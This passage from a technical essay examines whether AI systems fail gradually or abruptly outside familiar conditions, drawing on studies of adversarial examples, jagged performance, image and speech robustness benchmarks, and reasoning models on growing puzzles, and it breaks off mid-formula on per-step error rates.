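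A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so the formula isn't guaranteed to hold for it. Ford and colleagues therefore tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most pictures, the nearest error they could find was at roughly the distance the formula predicts. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31.4 away. Another attack, which could aim for any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

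Ford and colleagues proved a weaker result for classifiers of every kind. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from a theorem about the normal distribution, which implies that among all regions containing a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the median distance from a copy to the region is greatest when the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The guarantee covers only the noisy copies, so the original picture could in principle be further from any error.

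A model can therefore have a low average error rate and still fail suddenly on an input very close to one it handles correctly. Lowering the error rate moves the nearest errors farther away, but slowly. For a linear classifier, doubling the distance to the nearest error from 2.33σ to 4.65σ requires cutting the error rate in noise from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Averages can also make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose 1,000 photographs get steadily darker, and the network's answer for each one switches from right to wrong at a particular level of darkness. If those levels are evenly spaced, accuracy falls in a straight line even though each failure is abrupt. A smooth accuracy curve is good evidence of how many errors to expect in given conditions, but not of how suddenly the network will fail on a particular photograph.

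### The brake-fluid argument

Lohn compares attacks to draining a car's brake fluid, and the comparison works well for estimating failures where there is no attacker. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, random noise hardly ever points in the direction an attacker would choose. Laws also forbid attacking other people's systems, as they forbid tampering with cars.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this distinction into two measurements. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any error exists within a given distance of an input. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network's answer stays correct after a random change of limited size. A network could fail the first test on every picture and still score 99.9% on the second. Someone certifying a camera for dusty conditions mostly needs the second measurement.

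The comparison is less convincing as a reason to ignore the errors that attacks find. Draining the brake fluid changes the car, so the result is no evidence of how often working brakes fail. An adversarial example changes only the picture, so the network's error was there before the attack. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of pictures and often found an attacker's error in the same region as an error from random noise. In such a slice, the attacker's error differed only in how close it was to the original photograph.

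Small changes can also greatly reduce accuracy even when no attacker chose them. One ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of pictures with heavy noise added. On a published set of the same noisy pictures, saved as compressed JPEG files, it got only 10% right. The compression caused the drop, though a person can barely see the difference it makes. The noise had already badly degraded these pictures, so the result doesn't show that compression would do this to clean photographs.

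If attacks and ordinary noise expose some of the same errors, training against one should help with the other, and it often does. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved resistance to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose. But a certifier can't assume that a network that resists attacks will also cope with fog. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered its accuracy on pictures with very low contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

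### Gaps between known tasks

Language models can fail at tasks similar to ones they do well, even when nobody is attacking them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the models' performance as "jagged", because leading systems may excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic mistakes in a long piece of work. They also report that a model's accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when someone inserts an irrelevant fact. They call this "brittleness", although an extra sentence hardly puts a maths problem outside any bounds that a user would recognise. Models have overcome some of the limits listed in the report since it appeared in February, but miscounting was still a common error in the much later tests by Kelly and colleagues.

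Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains jaggedness as a result of patchy knowledge. In his mathematical model, tasks are points along a line. The AI system knows the right answer at certain points, which lie at random along the line, and estimates the answers in between from the nearest known point on either side. The true answers wander unpredictably between known points. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance t from one end is

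t(X − t)/X.

This is zero at both ends and peaks at X/4 in the middle. Every such task lies between two known ones, so these are all interpolation errors.

Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge. The pylons are the known tasks, and the planks between them sag more when the span is longer. Half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But out of every 10 metres, a person crossing the bridge walks only 2 on a short span and 8 on a long one. The average span under the walker's feet is

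0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Users meet a model's weak areas more often than one would expect from counting those areas, because the weak areas are larger than the others. Similarly, if a bridge has many short spans and a few long ones, the average span can be under 6 metres even though most of the walk across is on longer spans. If the planks are safe only on spans under 6 metres, an inspector who checks only the average span will wrongly approve the bridge.

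Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern gives spans of 1 and 4 metres. The average span under the walker's feet halves to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans proves a similar result for randomly placed pylons, where the variation in gap length relative to the average gap is the same at any density. By this account, a larger model makes smaller errors overall but is just as uneven.

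That conclusion depends on new knowledge arriving at random. If the builder put both new pylons in the 8-metre span, dividing it into three, the average span under the walker's feet would be only about 2.5 metres. Developers do something similar when they look for a model's weak spots and train it on them. Gans therefore treats evening out the gaps as a separate investment from adding knowledge.

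There is little data on whether real models are becoming less jagged. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) proposes an index for tracking jaggedness. The index is the standard deviation of a model's task scores, with each score measured in standard deviations above or below the human average. In an illustration with two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91.

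The newer model looks smoother, contrary to what Gans's model predicts for larger models. But this comparison uses only two tests, and the mathematics test has a maximum score of 15, only 2.50 standard deviations above the average. A model near the maximum on one test will look smoother when it improves on the other. The index also compares whole subjects, so it could fall while a model still gets one question right and a nearly identical one wrong.

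#### An experiment on the causes

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studied jaggedness in small networks that learned a game with known rules. In each round, the network sees a board with four weights in five slots and predicts whether the next board will be low, neutral or high. A board is low if the weights in its first slot total 12 units or less, high if they total 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low half of the time and high a quarter of the time. When it is on, those odds are reversed. To predict well, the network must therefore both read the current board and remember earlier ones.

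The networks' predictions were nearly perfect on average, with an error less than a thirtieth of the maximum Tsiokos had set for a pass. But after some specially constructed sequences of boards, each of the three networks gave probabilities that were off by about 25 percentage points, the same error a network would make if it had the switch the wrong way round.

Gaps in the training data explain only part of this. Training the networks on more boards near the cutoffs did not reliably stop them from misreading such boards. In another comparison, Tsiokos gave networks the exact total for every slot and varied only the format. When each possible total had its own input, the three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. When the total was given as a fraction of the maximum, they misread 317, 121 and 10. The training data and the information were the same, so the difference came from how easily the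 networks could use that information.

In Gans's bridge analogy, two bridges with identical pylons can still have different weak spots. The networks in this experiment had only about 40,000 connection strengths, and Tsiokos trained three for each condition, so it's uncertain how far the causes apply to large language models. The experiment does show that a tiny average error can coexist with large, repeatable failures, even when the task follows simple rules.

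### Groups hidden by an average

Errors that are rare overall may be common in a particular group of inputs. Tsiokos tested three networks on all 24,435 possible boards, and they misread 58, 328 and 87 of them. Only 930 boards, or 3.8%, have a first-slot total right next to a cutoff, but they accounted for 57, 289 and 87 of the errors. The worst network misread 31% of these boards and less than 0.2% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 1.3%.

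The same thing happens with groups of people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. If one question in a hundred were about Ethiopia and the rest were about the United States, overall accuracy would be 78.3%. Raising accuracy on the Ethiopian questions to 79% would add only 0.7 points, so a developer who watches only overall accuracy has almost no reason to notice or fix the problem.

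For someone in Ethiopia, such a model performs very differently from its average. A tester can find such a gap by reporting results for each group separately, but has to think of the group first. Knowing the rules of the game made it easy for Tsiokos to identify the boards near the cutoffs, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for photographs or conversations.

### Are these errors outside the bounds after all?

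A defender of the two-part definition can reply that such inputs only seem to be inside the bounds. Lohn takes this view of adversarial examples, and the geometry supports him. If real photographs vary in only about 20 independent directions, nearly every way of changing 150,528 brightness values leads away from them. An attacked picture would then have practically no chance of appearing in the training distribution. This argument isn't circular, because what counts as out of bounds doesn't depend on the network's answer.

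But it makes the bounds much less useful. They would pass within a few brightness steps of every photograph, and no driver or inspector could see whether a picture was inside them. Copies with random noise would also be out of bounds. In the example with an error rate of 1%, those copies are 167 times further from the original than the nearest error is, and the classifier gets 99% of them right. If leaving the bounds usually does no harm, the second half of the definition is mostly false for this kind of departure.

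Adversarial training makes the defence even harder to maintain. Lohn notes that including attacked pictures in the training set broadens the training distribution, so attacked pictures are no longer out of distribution. By that reasoning, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is failing inside its bounds when it gets almost a quarter of pictures wrong under attack. The defence therefore supports the first half of the definition only for networks without adversarial training.

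The argument has less support for jagged performance. In Tsiokos's game, boards next to a cutoff come up often, because high boards are drawn frequently and almost half of them are next to a cutoff. They made up roughly a fifth of the networks' training boards, so they were in-distribution by any reasonable standard. Questions about Ethiopian culture may well be scarce in a language model's training data, but a company that offers a general-purpose assistant in Ethiopia can hardly say that they fall outside its intended use.

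The definition might still work if the bounds can consist of many separate pieces. On Gans's bridge, they could include every point within 1 metre of a pylon. The planks would then sag little inside the bounds and much more outside them, roughly as the definition requires. But the bounds would cover only 4 of every 10 metres, and a walker who couldn't see the pylons wouldn't know where each safe piece ended.

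Gans also considers a walker who can see the pylons and so crosses only the short spans. A model that accurately reported its uncertainty on each task would give its users the same choice and make the two-part definition a practical guide. Without such reports, users have to learn from experience where a model is reliable. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways, even for users who learn as efficiently as possible.

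## How steeply accuracy falls in image and speech recognition

Under the second half of the two-part definition, a brittle system breaks once it leaves its bounds. Lohn tested this by damaging 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths. Five well-known image classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3, Xception and ResNet-50) then labelled the damaged photographs. Their training had included rotated, rescaled and recoloured pictures, but not the kinds of damage in the test.

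The damage consisted of three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large square that hid part of the picture, and many small squares that together hid about as much. In most cases it ranged from slight but noticeable to severe, though people could usually cope with even the strongest damage.

How accuracy fell depended on the kind of damage. Under Gaussian blur, which smears each pixel into its neighbours, it fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. Most other kinds of damage pushed it lower, some gradually and some more suddenly. Covering part of the picture with small squares hurt every network more than covering the same share with a single large one. The two VGG networks were fairly stable when pictures got darker or brighter, while Inception-v3 did poorly on those pictures but held up fairly well under noise.

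Lohn concluded that the networks lose accuracy in a way "not so starkly different from humans", even though nobody had designed them for damaged pictures. His curves alone can't establish this, because he didn't measure people's accuracy on the same pictures.

### The choice of scale

The shape of an accuracy curve also depends on how the experimenter spaces the distortion strengths. As Lohn pointed out, his large square grew in equal steps of width, so at half strength it hid only a quarter of the area it hid at full strength. Accuracy could therefore appear to fall slowly at first and then quickly, even if it fell in proportion to the area hidden. He chose a milder range for speckle noise and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) because they were harder for the networks than for people. With a wider range, more of the drop in accuracy would have occurred in the first few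 steps.

In general, suppose that accuracy A depends on the amount of damage s, and that the horizontal axis of the chart shows a strength number t. The slope on the chart is

dA/dt = dA/ds × ds/dt,

where ds/dt is the damage that each step adds. Wide steps make the fall look steep and narrow ones make it look gentle. By choosing steps that each cost the same accuracy, an experimenter can turn any steady decline into a straight line.

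Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, came close to doing this. They built a set of distorted pictures and chose most of the strengths so that accuracy would decline gradually. Some of their curves still have a steep part. One distortion lays a grid over the picture and makes its cells alternately lighter and darker. Over the last three strengths, a large classifier's accuracy went from 95.1% to 90.7% and then to 56.6%, so the final drop was almost eight times as large as the one before. But the distortion also increased more in the final step, where the change in brightness went from 125–150 units to 150–255. Measured from the middle of each range, accuracy fell by 0.18 points per unit in the earlier step and 0.52 in the last, which is about three times as steep.

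A different scale can also make a fall look sharper. Another distortion replaces each small tile of the picture with a different picture of similar colour. The same classifier's accuracy fell from 71.9% at a tile size of 6 to 35.8% at 8 and 14.3% at 16. The first drop is less than twice the second when measured per strength level, but nearly seven times the second when measured per unit of tile size.

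Comparing networks with people on the same inputs largely avoids this problem. Changing the scale stretches both accuracy curves equally, so whichever was more accurate at a given strength is still more accurate.

### People and image classifiers

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three networks, including VGG-19, on pictures degraded in twelve ways. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and both people and networks chose from the same 16 categories. They did about equally well on pictures with altered or missing colour. People did slightly better when the contrast was low and clearly better with noise, blur and rotation. These results suggest that networks of that generation declined faster than people under most kinds of damage, though Lohn correctly cited them as showing that people were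 not always clearly superior.

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reported that in other early results, accuracy on naturally degraded pictures was often as much as 30–40% lower than on clean ones. The standard test was ImageNet-C. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes it as containing 75 common corruptions involving noise, blur, weather and digital distortion.

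Newer models do much better on ImageNet-C, but perhaps only because its corruptions have become familiar. Li and colleagues point out that these models train on images from across the web, many of which are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Their own test, LAION-C, therefore uses six artificial distortions that should rarely appear online. They took the models' low accuracy on it as one sign that its images were out of distribution, which is the same circular inference that was a problem for closed models. However, a separate measure of how much two image collections differ gave about 70 between LAION-C and a large web collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

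The study compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. Across all distortions and strengths, the best classifier averaged 67.5% correct and the average person 47.0%. The best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, got 54.1% and 50.2%. The gap between classifiers and people varied a lot between distortions. On pictures with the light and dark grid, the best classifier scored 98.6% and the best person 63.4%, but on the tiled pictures the best person scored higher, with 58.0% to the best classifier's 53.6%.

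Li and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use clues in the background when stickers cover most of an object. This may explain some of the classifiers' advantage, but such clues would be less useful for a familiar object in an unusual place.

When Li and colleagues trained one classifier on distorted pictures, its accuracy on the tiled ones rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. At a tile size of 8, it rose from 35.8% to 88.7%. So the steep drop between sizes 6 and 8 came mostly from what the network had learned, and only slightly from a loss of information in the picture.

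People's accuracy also depends heavily on the type of damage. In *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), people recognised about 89% of 30 videos with severe damage to both sound and picture, almost twice the average person's score on LAION-C. A claim that networks' accuracy falls about as fast as people's therefore has to specify the damage.

#### Ordinary accuracy as a guide

A later version of ResNet-50 scored 81.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 19.9% on LAION-C. EVA-02, a much more recent classifier, scored 90.1% and 66.8%. The two tests have different numbers of categories, which also affects the gap between a classifier's two scores, but the classifiers can still be ranked on each test. For the 16 whose scores Li and colleagues list individually, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.96. This fits earlier findings that ordinary accuracy partly predicts accuracy under distribution shift.

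Bush and colleagues assumed in their simulations that more brittle components do better in normal conditions. These classifiers showed the opposite, as those with the best scores on ordinary pictures also kept the most accuracy on distorted ones. Many of the best classifiers had also been trained on very large collections of web data, so their higher ordinary accuracy may not be why they handled distortion better.

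The link between robustness and accuracy may be weaker for vision-language models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found such models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contained those corruptions.

More recent models vary widely. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-30B made between 56% and 71% as many errors on corrupted pictures as the reference model, Gemma 3 12B, depending on the type of corruption. On a harder set of questions, nearly all the models made about as many errors as Gemma, which was wrong more than two-thirds of the time even on clean pictures. These ratios compare total errors, so they don't show how steeply accuracy falls. A model that makes few errors on clean pictures can get a low ratio even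 if corruption doubles its errors.

### Speech recognition

Lohn's second example was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from 2015. A recogniser's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On clean audiobook recordings, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.15%, compared with 5.83% for people. On speech recorded in noisy places such as buses and cafés, the rates were 21.59% for Deep Speech 2 and 11.84% for people. The recogniser's error rate roughly quadrupled while people's doubled, although Lohn called the declines in accuracy comparable in size.

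Those two sets of recordings also have different speakers and sentences. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), the paper on the recogniser, reports a better control that Lohn left out, in which the speakers from the noisy set read the same sentences in a quiet place. From quiet to noise, the recogniser's error rate rose from 3.34% to 21.79% and people's from 3.46% to 11.84%. (The paper's figure for the recogniser in noise differs slightly from Lohn's.) Noise therefore added more than twice as much to the recogniser's error rate (18.5 points) as to people's (8.4 points), so the two declines are hard to call comparable.

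The human figures are uncertain. They come from paid online workers who could replay each clip as often as they liked, and the researchers kept the better of two transcripts, which makes people look more accurate. But a reviewer for ICML, a machine-learning conference, called the comparison skewed because people get only about 1% of words wrong on most clean speech. The workers may have been less careful than people who achieve that rate.

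Accents, however, raised the human workers' error rate more than the recogniser's. The workers' rate was 17.3 points higher for Indian speakers than for American or Canadian ones, while the recogniser's was 14.9 points higher. Most of the workers lived in the United States, so Indian accents were probably less familiar to them too.

These tests may not have taken Deep Speech 2 outside its bounds. Its engineers had added artificial noise to the training recordings, and Lohn acknowledged that the training data might also have included the accents.

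#### Newer recognisers

In ordinary background noise, the best recent speech recognisers lose less accuracy than people do. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, had 20 people and seven recognisers transcribe clean and noisy versions of 30 recordings, as well as versions processed by programs that try to remove the noise. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate. Its last column gives the results for the program that did the most harm.

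| Listener | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | After noise removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 69.0 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 68.5 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 73.4 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 77.9 |

Noise lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for Parakeet, 9.5 for people and 36.4 for the older QuartzNet. But the huge collections used to train Parakeet and Whisper already included noisy speech.

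The last column is a better test of unfamiliar conditions, because noise-removal programs leave distortions of their own, which de Oliveira and colleagues think are largely missing from the training data. Both recognisers did much worse on the processed recordings than on clean speech, but their decline was slightly smaller than people's. Parakeet lost 23.6 points, Whisper 20.2 and people 26.1.

People still do better than machines with some unusual kinds of damage. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) used speech compressed for radio, with bursts of transmission errors. People transcribed it better than Google's recogniser in every condition. They also beat Whisper in all but a few conditions with the shortest bursts, where the differences weren't statistically significant.

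Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested Arabic sentences at several levels of noise from passengers boarding an aircraft. The levels are ratios of speech to noise in decibels, so a negative number means the noise is louder.

| Listener | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Sighted people with normal hearing | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
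| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| People with impaired hearing, without hearing aids | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

Whisper's word error rate rose by 39 points, similar to the 35-point rise for sighted people with normal hearing. Blind people's rate rose by only 13 points, so whether a recogniser's accuracy falls at a "human" rate depends on which people it is compared with.

Where Whisper's error rate rises fastest depends on how noise is measured. Per decibel, it rises twice as fast over the last step as over the one before, but it rises fastest at the start when measured against the noise's power, which grows tenfold every 10 decibels. On either scale, Whisper is 1, 3, 5 and 5 points behind sighted people with normal hearing at the four noise levels.

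The study is small, with 40 people and 40 sentences, and some of its numbers conflict. At the loudest noise level, it gives Whisper error rates of 25% for commands and 20% for questions, which can't average to the overall figure of 45%. The similarity to sighted listeners is therefore only tentative evidence.

### Failures that an average hides

All of these curves are averages, so, as with the darkening photographs described earlier, they can be smooth even when individual failures are abrupt. If each picture has a limit beyond which the network always gets it wrong, average accuracy falls steeply only when many pictures have nearly the same limit.

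An average also can't show whether random noise makes a network fail on the same pictures every time or on different ones. Testers could find out by using many noisy copies of each picture, much as Romanou and colleagues used many versions of each question.

Corruption seems to lower accuracy more on some questions than on others. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that tests can include many questions whose answers hardly change under corruption, such as those about an object's colour, and that these hide the effect on the rest. For example, if the answers to four questions in five never changed, an average loss of 8 points would mean a loss of 40 points on the remaining fifth. The paper also found that mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy. Some answers must then change from wrong to right, so not every picture has a single limit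 below which the model is right and above which it is wrong. The average loss therefore understates how many answers change.

Speech provides clearer examples of sudden failure. Whisper sometimes gets stuck and repeats words that nobody said. On one clip, de Oliveira and colleagues recorded a word accuracy of −2061%, equivalent to nearly 650 errors in a 30-word clip. Because such failures distort averages, the researchers counted every negative score as zero, including those used in the table above. Without this correction, the clip-by-clip correlation between people's accuracy and that of a small Whisper model dropped from 0.82 to 0.32.

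So a recogniser can do better than people on average and still fail on single clips in ways people wouldn't. Neither result comes from tracking individual inputs step by step as the damage increases, which would be needed to measure how often a failure is abrupt.

### Drift towards a constant guess

One reason why average accuracy may decline mildly is that many networks fall back on a default answer as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared networks' outputs with the best answer they could give without seeing the input at all. If the training answers are y₁, …, y_N and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, this is the constant c that minimises

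[L(c, y₁) + … + L(c, y_N)] / N.

For an ordinary classifier, the constant c is the list of class frequencies, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes. On eight datasets, including images and text, outputs moved closer to c as the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by connection strengths and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training makes the layers respond mainly to the few directions in which the training examples differ. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that in trained networks, the biases alone produce an output close to the best single guess for all inputs.

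This could explain a gradual decline in accuracy. As the signal fades, the right answer's lead shrinks, and it disappears sooner for some pictures than for others. But Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial examples.

#### When the default is harmless

Whether the drift is safe depends on what the network does when it reaches the default. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a network 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of

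0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points.

The predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards therefore drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, and the network declined more often as the pictures got noisier. An ordinary classifier can't decline. At its default, it gives each class a probability of 10% but still has to choose one, so it will usually be wrong.

A user could add an option to decline to answer after the network is trained. If a correct label earns one point, a wrong label loses four, and declining earns zero, then a label that is right with probability p earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above 80%. This works if the network's output probabilities are still accurate on unfamiliar pictures, which is not guaranteed.

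The default can also be dangerous. Suppose 5% of a car's training pictures contain a pedestrian, and the car brakes when its detector puts the probability of a pedestrian above 50%. If the detector drifts towards its default in fog, it will estimate about 5%. That estimate is cautious in the statistical sense, but the car won't brake even if a pedestrian is ahead.

In practice, the default may not match the class frequencies either. One network that Geirhos and colleagues tested labelled almost every picture with strong noise "bottle". With a different distortion, its answers skewed towards "dog" or "bird". Class frequencies didn't fully explain these biases.

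### Where the fall is steep

Some steep losses in accuracy begin outside the network. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on normal and whispered speech. When people whispered, the error rate rose from 1.0% to 42.9% with one set-up of the Whisper model, but only from 1.2% to 2.1% with another. The first set-up used a speech-detection filter, which dropped much of the whispering before it reached the network. A filter that either passes or blocks a sound can make accuracy fall abruptly, much as a rule in an expert system can, even if the network's own accuracy declines gradually.

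Networks with narrow training can also fail abruptly by themselves. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise and found that it did no better than guessing on pictures with uniform noise, which looks much the same to people. When they trained the same kind of network on uniform noise, it outperformed people on pictures with that noise. This fits the two-part definition well, because the networks performed strongly on familiar noise but collapsed after a change that people barely notice. Today's large models learn from much more varied pictures, but many companies still train small networks for a single purpose.

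Ordinary blur can also greatly reduce a small network's accuracy. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026), blurring pictures of pets reduced a classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 25.9%. Without scores at milder levels of blur, or people's scores on the same pictures, nobody can tell whether accuracy collapsed suddenly.

The largest losses are in graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items using data on each item and its neighbours. In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four of these networks on small artificial graphs. They shifted the average of the input data by about five standard deviations and changed the data's spread. The mean squared error became 48 to 316 times as large, which means typical errors were about 7 to 18 times as large. The correlation between predictions and right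 answers fell from at least 0.75 to at most 0.23, so the predictions were nearly useless.

This loss is steep, but the test was extreme. In normally distributed data, a single value that far from the average occurs less than once in a million cases. Yan and colleagues tested only the normal condition and the extreme one, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly in between. The results also varied widely between training runs.

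The networks would still have made large errors if they had drifted towards a constant guess. The right answer in this experiment was a weighted sum of six inputs, with weights averaging about 1.5. If every input rose by 5, the average right answer would move from 0 to 6 × 1.5 × 5 = 45. A network that kept guessing 0 would then have a mean squared error of more than 2,000, whereas the four networks' average errors were between 165 and 805. Errors in predicting a number have no upper limit, unlike a classifier's accuracy, which can't fall below zero.

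## How steeply performance falls in language models and agents

A language model's task can get harder because the problem is more complex, it takes more steps, or the tools and instructions have changed. Some researchers have reported that performance collapses as problems grow, which would fit the second half of the definition, but a small, constant error rate at each step can produce much the same curve.

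### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Apple, is the best-known report of a collapse. It tests reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

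Each model attempted each size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. For all five reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to about zero beyond a size that differed between models. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point, the models also started to write out less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues supplied the solution procedure for two of the puzzles, but the models still failed at about the same size.

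Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the models got zero for not solving those puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the models cut long answers short. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution, several models did very well with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

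Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from their revised paper. However, most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Lawsen's argument about long answers is weaker, because by Lawsen's own estimate the models had room to write out solutions for at least 12 disks. In the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

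Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models can carry out a long procedure themselves, and the short program carries it out for them. But someone who only needs the puzzle solved has no reason to forbid programs. A model may collapse at 8 disks when working alone and still solve 15 by writing a program for a computer to run.

A rerun with a newer model reproduced the collapse in Tower of Hanoi but not the one in River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each puzzle size. To keep its Tower of Hanoi answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person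 boat, including on the three-pair puzzle that earlier models had failed. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

A model that fails with 5 pairs and succeeds with 100 is not failing because the problem is too large. The size at which a model fails can also change a lot without any change to the model. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 4 blocks in the block-stacking puzzle when Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in its word choice, but not until 30 blocks with the randomness on.

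*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work, using puzzles with fixed rules and adjustable difficulty to find where performance begins to collapse. The puzzle sizes at which 2025 models failed are probably a poor guide to where current models fail.

### Logic problems at graded difficulty

An experiment with logic problems found no common pattern of decline. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, gave five open models lists of conditions and asked whether all the conditions in each list could be true together. For example, the conditions might be that Ann or Ben must come to dinner, that Ann will come only if Ben does, and that Ben can't come. No guest list satisfies all three. A separate program determined the right answer to each problem.

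Qwen3-14B stayed above 90% accuracy as the problems got harder, while Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B fell below 30%. Llama3-70B stayed between 30% and 90% over four successive levels of difficulty. Its accuracy could still have dropped sharply from one level to the next, but it did not fall to zero as the puzzle-solvers' accuracy had.

At the levels where Llama3-70B had mixed success, it got 52.6% of the solvable problems right but only 15.9% of the unsolvable ones. Finding one working combination is enough to answer a solvable problem, but the model must rule out every combination to recognize an unsolvable one. On unsolvable problems, it usually kept testing combinations and then wrongly gave one as a solution.

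Sourav and Balwani then told it to split each problem into cases and look for contradictions, which raised its accuracy on a set of unsolvable problems from 13.3% to 85.0%. Some of this gain may reflect a bias towards answering "no solution", because the new instructions let the model claim a solution only after checking it in full, and the researchers graded only its verdict on these problems, not its proof. Still, much of the failure seems to have come from using the wrong method rather than from problems being too hard for the model to reason through.

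### A constant risk per step

Suppose a task has n steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of completing the task is then

P(success) = pⁿ.

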